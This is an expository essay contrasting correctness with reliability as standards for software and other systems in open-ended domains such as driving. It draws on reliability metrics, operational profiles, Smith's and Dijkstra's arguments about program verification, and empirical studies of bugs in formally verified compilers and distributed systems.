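# Reliability instead of correctness as the standard for systems in open-ended domains, and how it is assessed

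## What "correct" and "reliable" mean

Correctness and reliability are two standards for judging whether a system does its job. A system is correct if its behaviour agrees with its specification. The specification states what the system must do, in terms of some model of its task and surroundings. A system is reliable if it performs dependably, over a stated period or number of tasks, in the conditions it actually meets. The system may be a program, a machine, a person or an organisation, although most of the vocabulary comes from software engineering.

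Many simple programs pass or fail both standards together. The standards can give different results when the work takes place among people, weather and traffic, where nobody can write down beforehand everything that may matter. No complete statement of good driving exists, so a bus company judges its drivers by their licences, years on the road and accident records. Regulators have begun to treat driverless cars in a similar way. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that these require a car to obey traffic law and to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Only the first of these requirements has a written specification.

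### Specification, failure and fault

In *A position paper on Software Reliability*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described a specification as a contract between a program's programmer and its user. The user may rely on whatever the contract specifies, and the programmer is not to blame as long as the program meets it. If the contract treats inputs and outputs only as values, without regard to what they represent in the user's world, one can in principle determine mathematically whether the program is correct.

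Dijkstra rejected the term "software reliability" because he thought it conflated two questions: whether a program meets its specification, and whether a program that does so is any good in an environment that nobody has formally described. He called the first question scientific and the second unscientific, and declined to say which mattered more. His distinction is sound, but his rejection of the term is harder to accept. A bad specification harms a person who depends on a program as much as bad code does, so that person has good reason to want one answer that covers both. Reliability engineers try to provide it by counting how often a system fails its users, whatever the cause.

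Reliability is assessed by counting failures, but sources define failure differently. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) says a failure occurs when the outputs of a run do not conform to the requirements. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) says a service also fails if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Under the narrower definition, an event that no requirement covers can never count as a failure, however much damage it does. The broader definition, which fits what users care about, includes any occasion when the system does not do what was needed, even if the specification did not cover the case.

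A fault is a defect that can cause a failure. In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, a fault may lie dormant for years. When some input activates it, the system enters a wrong internal state, which leads to a failure only if it affects the service users receive.

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines reliability as an item's ability "to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions", wording it takes from the international standard ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022. A claim of reliability is therefore incomplete if it leaves out the period or the conditions. The document is a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising.

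Whether a system is reliable also depends on what "as required" means. According to a document from the Bureau of Indian Standards, a reliability assessment estimates how long an AI system will run without failure in a particular context, but does not establish whether its output is factually correct or fair. Someone must first decide what counts as a failure. A medical chatbot that never goes offline but often misstates doses is highly reliable if only outages count, and dangerously unreliable if false answers do.

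ISO/IEC 22989:2022, as quoted in another Bureau of Indian Standards document, defines reliability differently, as a "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", with no mention of time or conditions. This definition emphasizes consistency, meaning that the same task gives the same result each time. NIST uses a separate term, robustness, for the ability to perform well across varied circumstances, including unanticipated uses. Reliability and robustness are fairly easy to distinguish in a factory but harder on a city street, where no one can fully state the "given conditions".

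### Correct but unreliable, reliable but faulty

Microsoft's *Themes in reliable computing* gives an example of a system that is correct but not reliable. A bank customer opens a page that should show a balance of £154.38. Because of congestion elsewhere on the network, the page instead displays a polite message to try again later. The application is correct because it meets its specification, but the customer still does not know her balance or when she will be able to see it.

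A system can also be reliable without being correct. A watch that adds a leap day every fourth year is incorrect, because the Gregorian calendar skips the leap day in 2100, but it will show the right date every day until the end of February 2100.

Large software products contain many faults of this sort. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of use. A customer who ran such a system day and night for ten years would have roughly one chance in 500 of encountering any particular one of these faults. A manufacturer with 5,000 copies in constant use would hear about that fault about once a year. So a manufacturer can know of many faults even though most of its customers never encounter any of them.

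Repairing every known fault may not make a system more reliable, because a repair can introduce a worse fault. Littlewood and Strigini report that some large systems, after a long history of fixes, reach a point where the next fix is as likely to lower reliability as to raise it. Whether to leave a rare fault alone then depends on how serious its effects would be. It is more acceptable to leave a fault that could make a watch show the wrong date than one that could jam a rudder.

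### Measures of reliability

The right number for reliability depends on how a system does harm when it fails. Littlewood and Strigini describe four common measures.

| Measure | What it expresses | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | Expected failures per hour, mile or other unit of exposure | A system in continuous control of something dangerous, such as a moving train |
| Probability of failure on demand | The chance that the system fails when it has to act | A standby system, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor |
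| Probability of a failure-free mission | The chance of completing a task of natural length without a failure | A flight |
| Availability | The share of time during which the system is ready for use | A service whose losses grow with the length of an outage, such as airline booking |

An hourly failure rate would be of little use for a reactor's shutdown system, which may stand idle for years before it is needed. With aircraft controls, dangerous failures are most likely at take-off and landing, and a ten-hour flight has one of each, just as a one-hour flight does. An hourly rate therefore makes long flights look safer than they are, so Littlewood and Strigini suggest stating the requirement per flight instead.

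Availability can also mislead because it doesn't show how often a system fails. A system that goes down for one second every hour and a system that goes down once a year for two hours and 26 minutes both have an availability of about 99.97 per cent. The first fails 8,760 times a year and the second only once. For air traffic control, Littlewood and Strigini judge that frequent short outages are probably more dangerous than rare long ones, so a requirement on availability alone would miss the most important factor, the frequency of failure.

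A failure rate converts into a probability of survival if failures arrive independently and at a steady average rate, as calls reach a telephone switchboard. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. With a constant rate λ, the probability of running for a time t without failure is

R(t) = e^(−λt).

Suppose a system fails on average once every 10,000 hours. Its chance of running for 1,000 hours without failure is e^(−0.1), or about 90 per cent. Its chance of running for 10,000 hours without failure is only about 37 per cent, which surprises people who take the average to be a guaranteed minimum.

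Total operating time matters as much as the failure rate. Civil aviation's best-known requirement allows fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year life, and this counts only one of the many systems on board.

### Operational profiles

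Each of these figures depends on how a product is used as well as on the product itself. Musa and Ackerman define a program's operational profile as a specification of the inputs it receives in use and their relative frequencies. More broadly, an operational profile records the situations in which any system is used and how often each one occurs. If situation i makes up a share pᵢ of all uses, and the system fails in that situation with probability qᵢ, then the overall probability of failure per use is the sum of the products pᵢqᵢ. This probability can differ between users of the same system because the pᵢ depend on the user, even though the qᵢ depend only on the system.

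Suppose an accounting program fails on one in every 100 foreign-currency invoices and never on domestic-currency ones. A village shop where one invoice in 1,000 is foreign sees a failure once in 100,000 invoices and thinks the program is excellent. An exporter that bills half of its customers abroad sees a failure once in 200 invoices, which is 500 times as often as the shop, even though both run the same code.

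Littlewood and Strigini call it a truism that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another. They also wrote, in 1993, that no method existed for testing a program in one environment and predicting its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure how demanding an environment was. The accounting example is easy only because the fault is confined to one labelled category of use.

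Testers can change the measured failure rate by choosing different tests. In a project that Musa and Ackerman use as an illustration, the testers avoided repeating similar cases in order to find faults sooner. As a result, the software failed about twice as often per hour of running in the test laboratory as they expected it to fail in ordinary use.

The profile is also a partial reply to Dijkstra, who held that most environments are too ill-defined for scientific treatment. It describes the environment statistically without defining it, which is often enough for a telephone exchange or a cash machine. It works less well where the list of situations is endless.

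### Closed tasks, open-ended domains and the operational design domain

Sorting a list is a closed task because every input is a list, and only the list's items and their order matter. The output must contain exactly the items of the input, in sorted order, and these two requirements specify the task completely. A closed task need not be small. There are infinitely many lists, and Musa and Ackerman point out that even a fairly modest program has far more possible combinations of inputs than anyone could test.

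Driving in a city is an open-ended task because nobody can list in advance all the objects, events and circumstances that bear on it. A specification may require a car to stop for pedestrians, but the people writing it must then decide whether a police officer waving traffic through counts as a pedestrian, and what the car should do about a mattress sliding off the van ahead. However many such cases they settle, new ones will come up. An operational profile, which lists the situations a system is expected to face and how often, is incomplete for the same reason, since it can't include a situation that no one has thought of. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argued that every computer system relies on a model that doesn't fully match the world, however careful its designers are.

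Engineers of automated vehicles respond by narrowing the task to an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions within which a system is meant to operate. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the British standards body's vocabulary, lists restrictions on surroundings, place and time of day, and on the kinds of road and traffic that must be present or absent. Standardland's *ODD* gives two examples. One is a feature that drives only in slow traffic on controlled-access freeways, in fair weather and between good lane markings. The other is a vehicle that stays within a fixed area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

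The chosen domain determines what a system must handle. ASAM, an industry standards association, contrasts a low-speed shuttle on a set urban route, which must deal with pedestrians and cyclists, with a motorway system confined to dry, divided roads. Saying that one is more reliable than the other would mean little without stating their domains. A "level 5" vehicle has an unlimited domain, according to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, a catalogue entry for the international standard on specifying such domains. The draft UN rules also emphasize defining the operational design domain (ODD), according to the law firm note Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

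An operational design domain (ODD) narrows an open-ended domain, but what remains is still open-ended. It limits broad conditions such as road type, light and speed, and unforeseen events can still happen within those limits. For example, a mattress can fall off a van travelling at 20 miles per hour in daylight. Conditions can also change during a journey, so a car restricted to dry roads has to detect when rain starts and respond safely, and it may fail to do so.

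### Level and confidence

A reliability claim has a level, which is how dependable the system is supposed to be, and a degree of confidence, which is how strongly the evidence supports that level. Musa and Ackerman give a model sentence stating, with a given percentage of confidence, that the probability of 1,000 hours of failure-free processor time in a defined environment is at least 0.995. The level is 0.995, which corresponds to a failure rate of about one in 200,000 hours by the formula above. The percentage of confidence depends on the testing, and more testing could raise it without any change to the software.

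Their worked example shows how much the failure rate reported for the same program and the same test can depend on the confidence required. The system had failed 98 times in about 11 hours of processor time, with programmers correcting faults along the way. The most likely failure rate at that point was 0.85 per hour. At 75 per cent confidence, the data supported only the claim that the rate was no higher than 1.18 per hour, and at 95 per cent confidence, no higher than 1.47.

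A system's reliability and confidence in that reliability can move in opposite directions. When a programmer repairs a fault, the software has probably improved, but the earlier evidence all concerns the old version, and the repair may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only apparent way to regain high confidence is to run the repaired software without seeing a failure arise from the fix, and that it takes a long time for such running to support a strong claim. They conclude that engineers might build a system that meets the most demanding requirements but would not know it until the system had been in service for a very long time.

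## Arguments from theory: why correctness cannot be guaranteed in an open-ended domain

Mathematical proof seems a faster way to gain confidence in a system than running it for years, because a proof can cover every possible input, including inputs no tester would think to try. Since the 1960s computer scientists have worked on program verification, which means proving that programs meet their specifications. In the 1970s and 1980s they and several philosophers argued, often angrily, about whether such proofs could guarantee that a system will behave well in the world.

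The most general argument that correctness cannot be guaranteed is in *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), a paper for a symposium in Budapest on unintentional nuclear war. Smith asked whether people could feel safer if the programs that control nuclear weapons were proved correct. He answered no, for reasons that apply to household appliances as well as to missiles.

### The moon over Thule

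On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the report because international tension was fairly low, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. They were right. The radar had picked up its own signals bouncing off the rising moon. An attempt to override the fault failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable. Smith took the story mainly from a 1972 book that relied on newspaper reports, so the details may be less certain than the outline.

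The designers had not foreseen echoes from the moon. Smith argued that the program worked properly according to their picture of the world, and that the picture was too simple. Nobody had proved the program correct, but he saw no reason to think a proof would have exposed the problem, because anyone writing a formal specification would have started from the same picture.

### Smith's argument

Designers of a computer system first form a model of the problem and then write the program in terms of that model. A system that gives patients a drug needs a model of how fast the body absorbs it, which might treat the rate as proportional to weight. Designers of automatic traffic lights treat vehicles as pieces of metal, which detectors under the road can sense. Bicycles often contain too little metal to trigger the detectors. Smith once saw a tractor caught halfway across a junction when the lights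 changed, because it moved more slowly than the model allowed for.

Every model leaves things out. The drug model includes a patient's weight but not his taste in music. Smith did not regard this as a defect, since anyone who tried to account for everything would be unable to act. But one of the omissions may matter, and nobody can tell which by studying the model alone.

Smith thought some theorists treated computers as pure mathematical objects, and he reminded them that "we plug them in". A system's actions affect the real world, including whatever its designers ignored. An injection, for example, goes into the whole patient, not just the parts the designers considered.

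A proof of correctness shows that any system that follows a program's steps will produce the result described in its specification. The specification describes what the designers want, such as one milk delivery to each shop by the shortest total route. The program lists the steps, such as driving four blocks north, turning right and stopping at the grocer's. Both are written in terms of the same model of the world, so if that model leaves out roadworks, the proof can be valid and the milk can still arrive late.

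Smith therefore wanted to call the result of such a proof "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". He wrote that logicians have a precise theory of how descriptions relate to models, but nobody has a theory of how models relate to the world. Simulation does not solve this problem, because programmers build the simulated world from a model too, and the designers at Thule would probably have left the moon out of a simulator if they had built one.

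### Two numbers and a refrigerator

A specification can also fail to express what its author wants. Smith imagines a program for factoring a number C, whose specification requires it to produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets this specification, then tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but the programmer forgot to specify that neither answer may be 1. Even with that condition added, the program may still return −1 and −14.

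Asking for two whole numbers greater than 1 would exclude the negative answers. But no such pair exists for a prime number like 13, so the specification must also define what the program should do with primes. Because arithmetic is a closed task, a careful author can complete the specification by adding that rule and the permitted range of C.

The list of requirements in a contract for a refrigerator has no natural end. Smith's first draft requires an internal temperature of 3 to 6 degrees Celsius, a power consumption of no more than 200 watts, a manufacturing cost below $100 and a volume of half a cubic metre. A supplier could meet these conditions with a well-chilled plastic bag, or with a machine that weighs over a ton and throws things at anyone who opens the door.

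A good refrigerator can also fail to meet the same contract. Its temperature will not stay between 3 and 6 degrees if a customer runs a toaster inside it, takes it into space or unplugs it. Most people would blame the customer, but the contract would have to describe proper use to support that judgment, and proper use is as hard to list completely as the properties of a good refrigerator. Ordinary contracts work despite these gaps because the people who read them use common sense, which Smith observed was absent from the programs of 1985.

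He thought some subjects were easier to model than others. He took the term "systematic domains" from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, meaning areas where the relevant objects, properties and relationships are most clearly and regularly defined in advance. Warehouse stock, bacterial infections of the blood and the flight paths of aircraft approaching an airport are fairly systematic. Negotiation and teaching are much less so. One activity can contain both kinds of problem. For example, telephone companies model lines, connections and patterns of use very well, but nobody could model what the callers will say.

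### Reliable people and correct acts

People also act on incomplete models, and Smith thought that they allow for this when they judge one another. His example is a soldier sent to war with instructions to obey his commander, help his comrades and honour his country. If he murders women and children because an officer told him to, a court martial can convict him, because the army expects him to notice when an instruction should not apply. Smith concluded that people call single actions correct or incorrect but call a person reliable. A reliable and experienced person with good judgement will get the most actions right, though not all of them.

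This is a remark about ordinary speech, so it cannot by itself show how anyone ought to judge machines. The earlier steps support it, because if no set of instructions covers every case, doing a job well must take more than following instructions.

Smith argued that people usually accept a program because it has worked well enough, for long enough, in the setting where they need it. He thought a proof could at best add to the confidence they gain from that experience. Some systems can never build up such a record. One was the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile shield known as Star Wars, which only a nuclear war could have tested in real use. Planners estimated that it would need at least ten million lines of code, while the largest programs that anyone had proved correct ran to a few hundred lines.

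The other moral concerns people who would respond by building judgement and responsibility into the computer. Smith objected that people exercise judgement without knowing how they do it, so they do not know how to program it, though he did not call this impossible. He added that even a responsible machine would sometimes do the wrong thing, as responsible people do.

Smith returned to this subject in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence: Reckoning and Judgment*. He used "reckoning" for the calculation that computers perform, however impressive, and "judgment" for the thought of a thinker who cares whether their picture of the world is true and takes responsibility for acting on it. He held that AI systems of the time, including those that learned from data, could only reckon. His older objection has less force against systems that learn from examples, since nobody has to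 describe a skill before such a system can acquire it. Even so, a buyer could hardly inspect a machine for judgment. She would have to learn from experience how it behaved in situations that its makers had not prepared it for.

### Dijkstra's theorem and hammer

Dijkstra also saw a gap between formal texts and the world, but he concluded in *A position paper on Software Reliability* that scientists should concentrate on whether programs meet their specifications, because they can contribute more there than other people can. He also gave a reason to distrust experience. People learn to use a hammer by hammering, since a slightly different blow has a slightly different effect, but changing one character of a program's input can change the result completely, and the number of possible inputs is enormous. He therefore compared a program to a mathematical theorem, which people can use safely only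 if they know exactly what it states and under which conditions it holds.

Because a program can behave erratically from one input to the next, success on a few familiar cases is not a good enough reason to trust it. This is a weaker objection to a large record of use. If someone draws cases at random from the operational profile, the share that fail estimates the failure probability, however erratic the program is. An opinion pollster can likewise estimate an election result without assuming that neighbours vote alike. The estimate gives no assurance about any particular input, and it may be wrong for a different profile. But knowing the specification does not remove the user's uncertainty either. Dijkstra wrote that users can never justify their use of a program any better than they understand the environment in which they use it.

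### Ladkin's criticism of Smith

In *Limiting Program Verification* (1996), Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist who studied aircraft accidents, attacked the premises of Smith's argument. He denied that every description of the world is a model in the sense that Smith needed. A tenth-scale aircraft in a wind tunnel is a model in this sense, because it is a separate object that resembles the real aircraft in some respects and differs from it in others. But someone who counts five oranges in a bowl has made no such object, and ignores the oranges' colour and taste without saying anything false about the bowl. Similarly, the sentence "my jacket is red" is true or false whatever the speaker leaves out about its pockets. Ladkin complained that Smith merely asserted, without argument, that leaving things out must distort.

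Ladkin also adapted an argument from the philosopher George Berkeley. On a common reading, John Locke held that people perceive only ideas in their own minds, which resemble the objects outside. Berkeley replied that people who perceive only their ideas could never find out whether those ideas resembled anything. Similarly, designers who knew the world only through models could never discover that a model fitted it badly. But designers do discover this, as they did at Thule, so they must have some other access to the world. Ladkin concluded that they can sometimes write a specification directly about the world.

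He described two ways to keep a specification rigorous when parts of a system are unreliable. The specification's author can write "either the hardware has failed or the system does P", which remains true if a circuit board breaks. If the system has human operators, the author can specify what will happen if they follow their instructions.

Ladkin's criticism refutes the claim that every system depends on a model. The specification of a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers concerns only numbers, and Smith had already conceded that mathematics was a special case. But finding a greatest common divisor is a closed task. For missile warning and drug dosing, Ladkin agreed that people may be unable to establish precisely whether the system does what its users intend, and he called requirements the logical weak point.

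Another difference between the jacket and the radar supports Smith's argument. A true description of a jacket stays true however much it omits. The warning system, however, depended on the assumption that certain echoes came only from missiles. That assumption covers everything in the sky, so overlooking the moon made it false. Designers who decide in advance when a machine should act in an open-ended domain rely on many such assumptions.

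### Unread proofs and physical machines

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, made a sociological case against program verification. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another and use the result in their own work. Two teams of topologists, one American and one Japanese, once announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs, and neither could find the other's mistake. The evidence favored the American result only after a third team produced another proof of it. Nobody gives a program's proof that much attention, they argued, because it is long, dull and tied to one program. They imagined a programmer who puts 300 lines into an automatic verifier, gets back 20,000 lines of proof with the message "VERIFIED", and still does not know within what limits the program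 will work.

Computers can check proofs that people will not read. McCarthy (1989) pointed out in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* that researchers had expected from the beginning that such proofs would be too long and dull to check by hand, and had meant computers to check them. Researchers have since verified compilers and operating-system kernels with computer-checked proofs, although De Millo and colleagues had predicted that no one would ever verify a system large enough for real work.

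Their argument about where specifications come from has held up better. A requirement starts as an informal wish and ends as a formal text, so someone has to take an informal step between the two that no proof covers. Real requirements are also long and change often. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, involved more than 3,000 rates of pay.

In *Fetzer* (2019), a message to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin still found their account of mathematical proof largely accurate. Commenting on his own *Letter to the Editor* (1979), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport credited them with excellent observations but thought they had framed the debate badly. In his view, they contrasted sensible engineering that ignored proof with a faith in proof that only naive advocates held, although he admitted there were quite a few of those. Some readers did take the paper as a reason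 to ignore proof altogether. Pomerantz, a manager of business computing, wrote in his *Letter to the Editor* (1979) that he valued it for explaining why he should not look for formal proofs of his company's programs.

In a 1988 article, the philosopher James Fetzer gave a different reason for doubt. Mathematicians can prove things about an algorithm, which is abstract, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, and people learn how physical things behave only from experience. Ten researchers replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), calling the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and denying that anyone in their field had promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that Dijkstra and the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare had promised one.

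Fetzer's claim that proofs can never apply to physical systems was too broad. Ladkin (1995), in *Networks and distributed systems*, gave a counterexample using a specification that permits any behaviour. His refrigerator is a physical object and provably satisfies this specification, even without a plug, though the proof does not show whether the refrigerator works.

Fetzer's gap between mathematics and machinery is real, but it is seldom the largest. The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, noted that the same gap exists in all applied mathematics, and that engineers' models of computers are better than most. He worried far more about models of the setting in which a computer works, especially its users, whom he considered much harder to model than the solar system. Figures that Ladkin cites support this concern. In one classification of failures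 in critical computer systems, over 95 per cent involved neither broken hardware nor software that violated its specification.

### Proofs with conditions

McCarthy suggested distinguishing two kinds of specification to avoid claiming too much for proofs about programs. Philosophers of language call commanding someone to do something an illocutionary act, and getting him to do it a perlocutionary one. A program that controls landings at an airport can have a specification of each kind. The illocutionary specification relates the program's inputs to its outputs. It might require the program to clear an aircraft to land only after its inputs indicate that the previous one has left the runway. Mathematicians can determine from the program's text whether it meets this requirement. The perlocutionary specification is that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on accurate sensors, working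 radios, obedient pilots, sound aircraft and the absence of any aircraft not using the system.

If mathematicians write these conditions down as assumptions, they may be able to prove that the aircraft will land safely whenever all of them hold. Let A be the event that all the assumptions hold on a given landing. Such a proof would rule out failure when A occurs, so

P(failure) ≤ P(not A).

Suppose that an aircraft outside the system turns up during one landing in 10,000 and that the other assumptions never fail. The proof then supports the claim that at most one landing in 10,000 will go wrong. To support a stronger claim, engineers would have to show that the system can cope with stray aircraft. Somebody also has to observe the airport to find out how often such aircraft appear. Even then, the limit holds only if the proof's theory of pilots and aircraft is true, and that theory may omit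 something important.

### A standard for single acts

Counting a system's failures requires a standard for what it should have done, so reliability may still seem to depend on correctness. If nobody can define correct behaviour in an open-ended domain, it is unclear where that standard would come from.

In practice, judging one act afterwards is much easier than writing a rule for all acts beforehand. Once people knew that the moon had set off the Thule alarm, they could agree that the alarm was false, although nobody had mentioned the moon in advance. De Millo and colleagues give a simpler example, SYNCHEM, a program for synthesising organic chemicals. The program works if it synthesises a chemical. They could not see how to turn this standard into a formal specification, but a chemist can apply it without one.

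Agreement is harder to reach when people want different things. Smith describes a country whose people want peace. Their president thinks peace requires a strong defence, his defence department thinks this requires nuclear weapons, and eventually a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between a two-volt and a four-volt signal. The program may do everything the technician intended and still not give the people what they wanted. Whether a system is judged to have failed can also depend on what counts as the system. At Thule, the radar and its program failed, but the station together with the people who assessed the alarm reached the right conclusion.

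Assessors' mistakes limit how low a failure rate they can measure. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 acts and its assessors misjudge one act in 100, whether good or bad. They will record about 11 failures per 1,000 acts, and about ten of these will be good acts they misjudged. Assessors can measure reliability without a complete specification, but only if they make mistakes less often than the system does.

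### Which situations count

A failure rate also depends on which situations one includes. The same difficulty arises for reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed this objection in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). A woman who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon and recognises a maple tree is using her eyes, using them in good light and identifying a tree by its leaves. Each of these processes has its own success rate, and reliabilism does not specify which rate matters. In probability theory, this difficulty is called the reference class problem, which the logician John Venn described in the nineteenth century. A 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to several groups with different death rates, and an insurer has to choose among them.

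The choice of class would make a large difference at Thule. One false alarm in all the station's hours of operation might look respectable. But if we count only the occasions when the moon was in the radar's beam, the system may have failed every time. Narrowing the class to the moonrise of 5 October 1960 leaves a single case, with a failure rate of either zero or one. That rate shows only whether the system was correct on that occasion and can't be used to predict whether it will be correct on the next.

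Reliabilists need a principled way to choose, for each belief, the class of cases over which to measure reliability, and the choice can't depend on who is asking. A person deciding whether to depend on a machine can choose the class that matches how she plans to use it, and engineers record such choices in operational profiles and operational design domains. But the most relevant class often has the least data. Suppose a delivery robot has failed twice in 10,000 trips, both times among its 20 trips in snow. Its maker can truthfully advertise one failure in 5,000 trips. A customer in a snowy town should expect a rate closer to one in ten, but that estimate rests on only 20 trips.

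### What survives

Smith's argument holds in a narrower form than he gave it. A proof that a program meets its specification may be nearly all that anyone needs in a closed task, but in an open-ended domain some assumption behind the proof may still be false or missing. People can estimate the chance of that only from experience.

Experience is incomplete too, since any record covers a limited number of past situations. But unlike proof and simulation, it can reveal situations that nobody thought of. The designers at Thule could have tested their program for years against their own model, which left out the moon, without discovering the omission, but a radar operating under the real sky was certain to detect the moon before long.

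## Mathematical proof: what verified software has and has not delivered

Over the past few decades, researchers have written several substantial programs with machine-checked proofs that the programs meet their specifications. Other researchers have tried to break these programs, which provides some evidence of how proof performs in practice. If proof works as its supporters hope, testers should find far fewer faults in a verified program than in an ordinary one, and any they do find should lie outside the part the proof covers.

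### Random tests of compilers

A compiler translates a program written in a programming language into instructions that a machine can run. Compilers suit formal verification well because the programming language and the machine's instructions both have written definitions. Compilers also matter to proofs about other programs, since a faulty compiler can turn a program that was proven correct into machine code that does something different.

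*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a three-year search for faults in compilers for C, the language of most operating systems. The researchers' tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that each print a single number computed from the program's variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the numbers it printed, so they never had to work out what the correct number was. If the numbers differed, at least one compiler was wrong. With three or more compilers, they could suspect the one in the minority.

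The main difficulty in building Csmith was generating programs with only one permitted meaning. The C standard leaves 191 kinds of operation undefined, such as letting a signed integer grow too large for its storage, and lets the compiler choose between options in 52 other cases. Two correct compilers can give different results for a program that depends on any of these, so Csmith has to avoid them or ensure they cannot affect the output.

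The researchers tested 11 compilers and reported more than 325 faults that the developers had not known about. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. They found 79 of the faults in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two best-known open-source compilers. GCC's developers considered 25 of theirs serious enough to hold up a release. One version of GCC, shipped with Ubuntu Linux, miscompiled a short function so that 1 came out greater than 255.

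One of the 11 compilers, CompCert, came with a proof. Yang and colleagues found a handful of crashes in it, and six faults that made it produce wrong code. All six were in the front end, the part that first reads the program, which the proof did not yet cover. Two more faults came from the proof's description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert's developers had assumed that the program that processes the compiler's output would reject oversized numbers, and it did.

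The researchers found no faults in CompCert's middle end, which rewrites programs to make them run faster. At least 124 of the 281 faults they found in GCC and LLVM were in the middle end. Partly in response to the reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, his development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors, despite about six years of processor time spent looking for them.

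They also added 10,000 random programs to GCC's own tests, which raised the share of GCC's lines that the tests executed only from 75.1 to 75.6 per cent. Many of the faults were therefore probably in lines that the ordinary tests already ran, but with inputs that did not trigger them. A proof also covers the other inputs, which may be why proof did so well.

Csmith's programs contained no text strings, floating-point numbers or recursion, so the clean result does not extend to code that uses them. The programs also do not resemble those people write, so the study does not measure how often a compiler fails in ordinary use.

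### Bugs in verified distributed systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. These systems keep copies of the same data on several servers so that a service can continue when one server crashes. The servers follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies in agreement, and such protocols are notoriously difficult to implement.

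The researchers read the code and specifications, and ran the systems while dropping or duplicating network messages and interrupting disk operations. They found 16 bugs.

| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the code that connects the proven part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | Verdi erased its saved data before it had safely written the replacement, so a crash in between lost data |
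| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool treated a crash of the prover as a success |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once |
| Protocols | 0 | |

Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs could make a server crash or hang, which these systems are meant to prevent. Most came from a false assumption about the environment the software ran in. Chapar's proof assumed a network that delivers every message exactly once, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose messages or deliver them twice. One of Verdi's crashes began in code generated from the proven part of the system. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others, a function ran out of memory while listing the requests it had missed. The function was logically correct, but the proof did not cover its memory use.

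IronFleet's program carried out each request only once, although its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues removed the safeguard by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never understood the specified property to include the safeguard, and they did not accept that its omission from the specification was a bug. Someone who relied on the proof to build a payment service might have considered it a bug, because the proof did not rule out carrying out the same payment twice.

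The best result for proof is that the researchers found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, although they looked for them specifically during more than eight months of work. In one year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs, they counted 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They attributed the difference to redundancy, because a programming mistake survives verification only if someone has also made a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier.

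They declined to compare total numbers of bugs, since the unverified systems were larger, had more features and had many more users to report problems. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, objected that the useful comparison is with other techniques at equal cost. A team with a fixed budget needs to know whether proof or something else will give it the most reliable program. Both studies give good reason to believe that proof can almost eliminate certain faults, but neither shows whether spending the same money on reviews and tests would have removed more faults overall.

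### Two problems with proof as evidence

In 1993, before either study, Littlewood and Strigini described two problems with using a proof as evidence of reliability. The first is that the proof may be wrong, because a person or proof-producing software made a mistake. An assessor could in principle put a probability on this. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the proof about landing aircraft, described earlier, is unsound, and that its assumptions fail on one landing in 10,000. The chance of failure on the next landing is then at most 0.0011, and most of that comes from her doubt about the proof.

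She would struggle to justify the figure of one in 1,000, though. Even if she found the proof unsound, she would not know how bad the program was, since a program with a faulty proof may fail constantly or never. IronFleet had an extreme case of this problem. Its distribution contained incompatible files that crashed the prover, and the build tool ignored the crash, so it accepted any program, including one that asserted a falsehood.

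Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to reduce this first problem greatly. They considered the second more fundamental because a proof concerns a formal description of the product and its environment, which leaves the gap between model and world that Smith described. Bridge builders face the same gap and allow for it by making beams stronger than their calculations require. Programmers can seldom do this because software has no clear equivalent of load.

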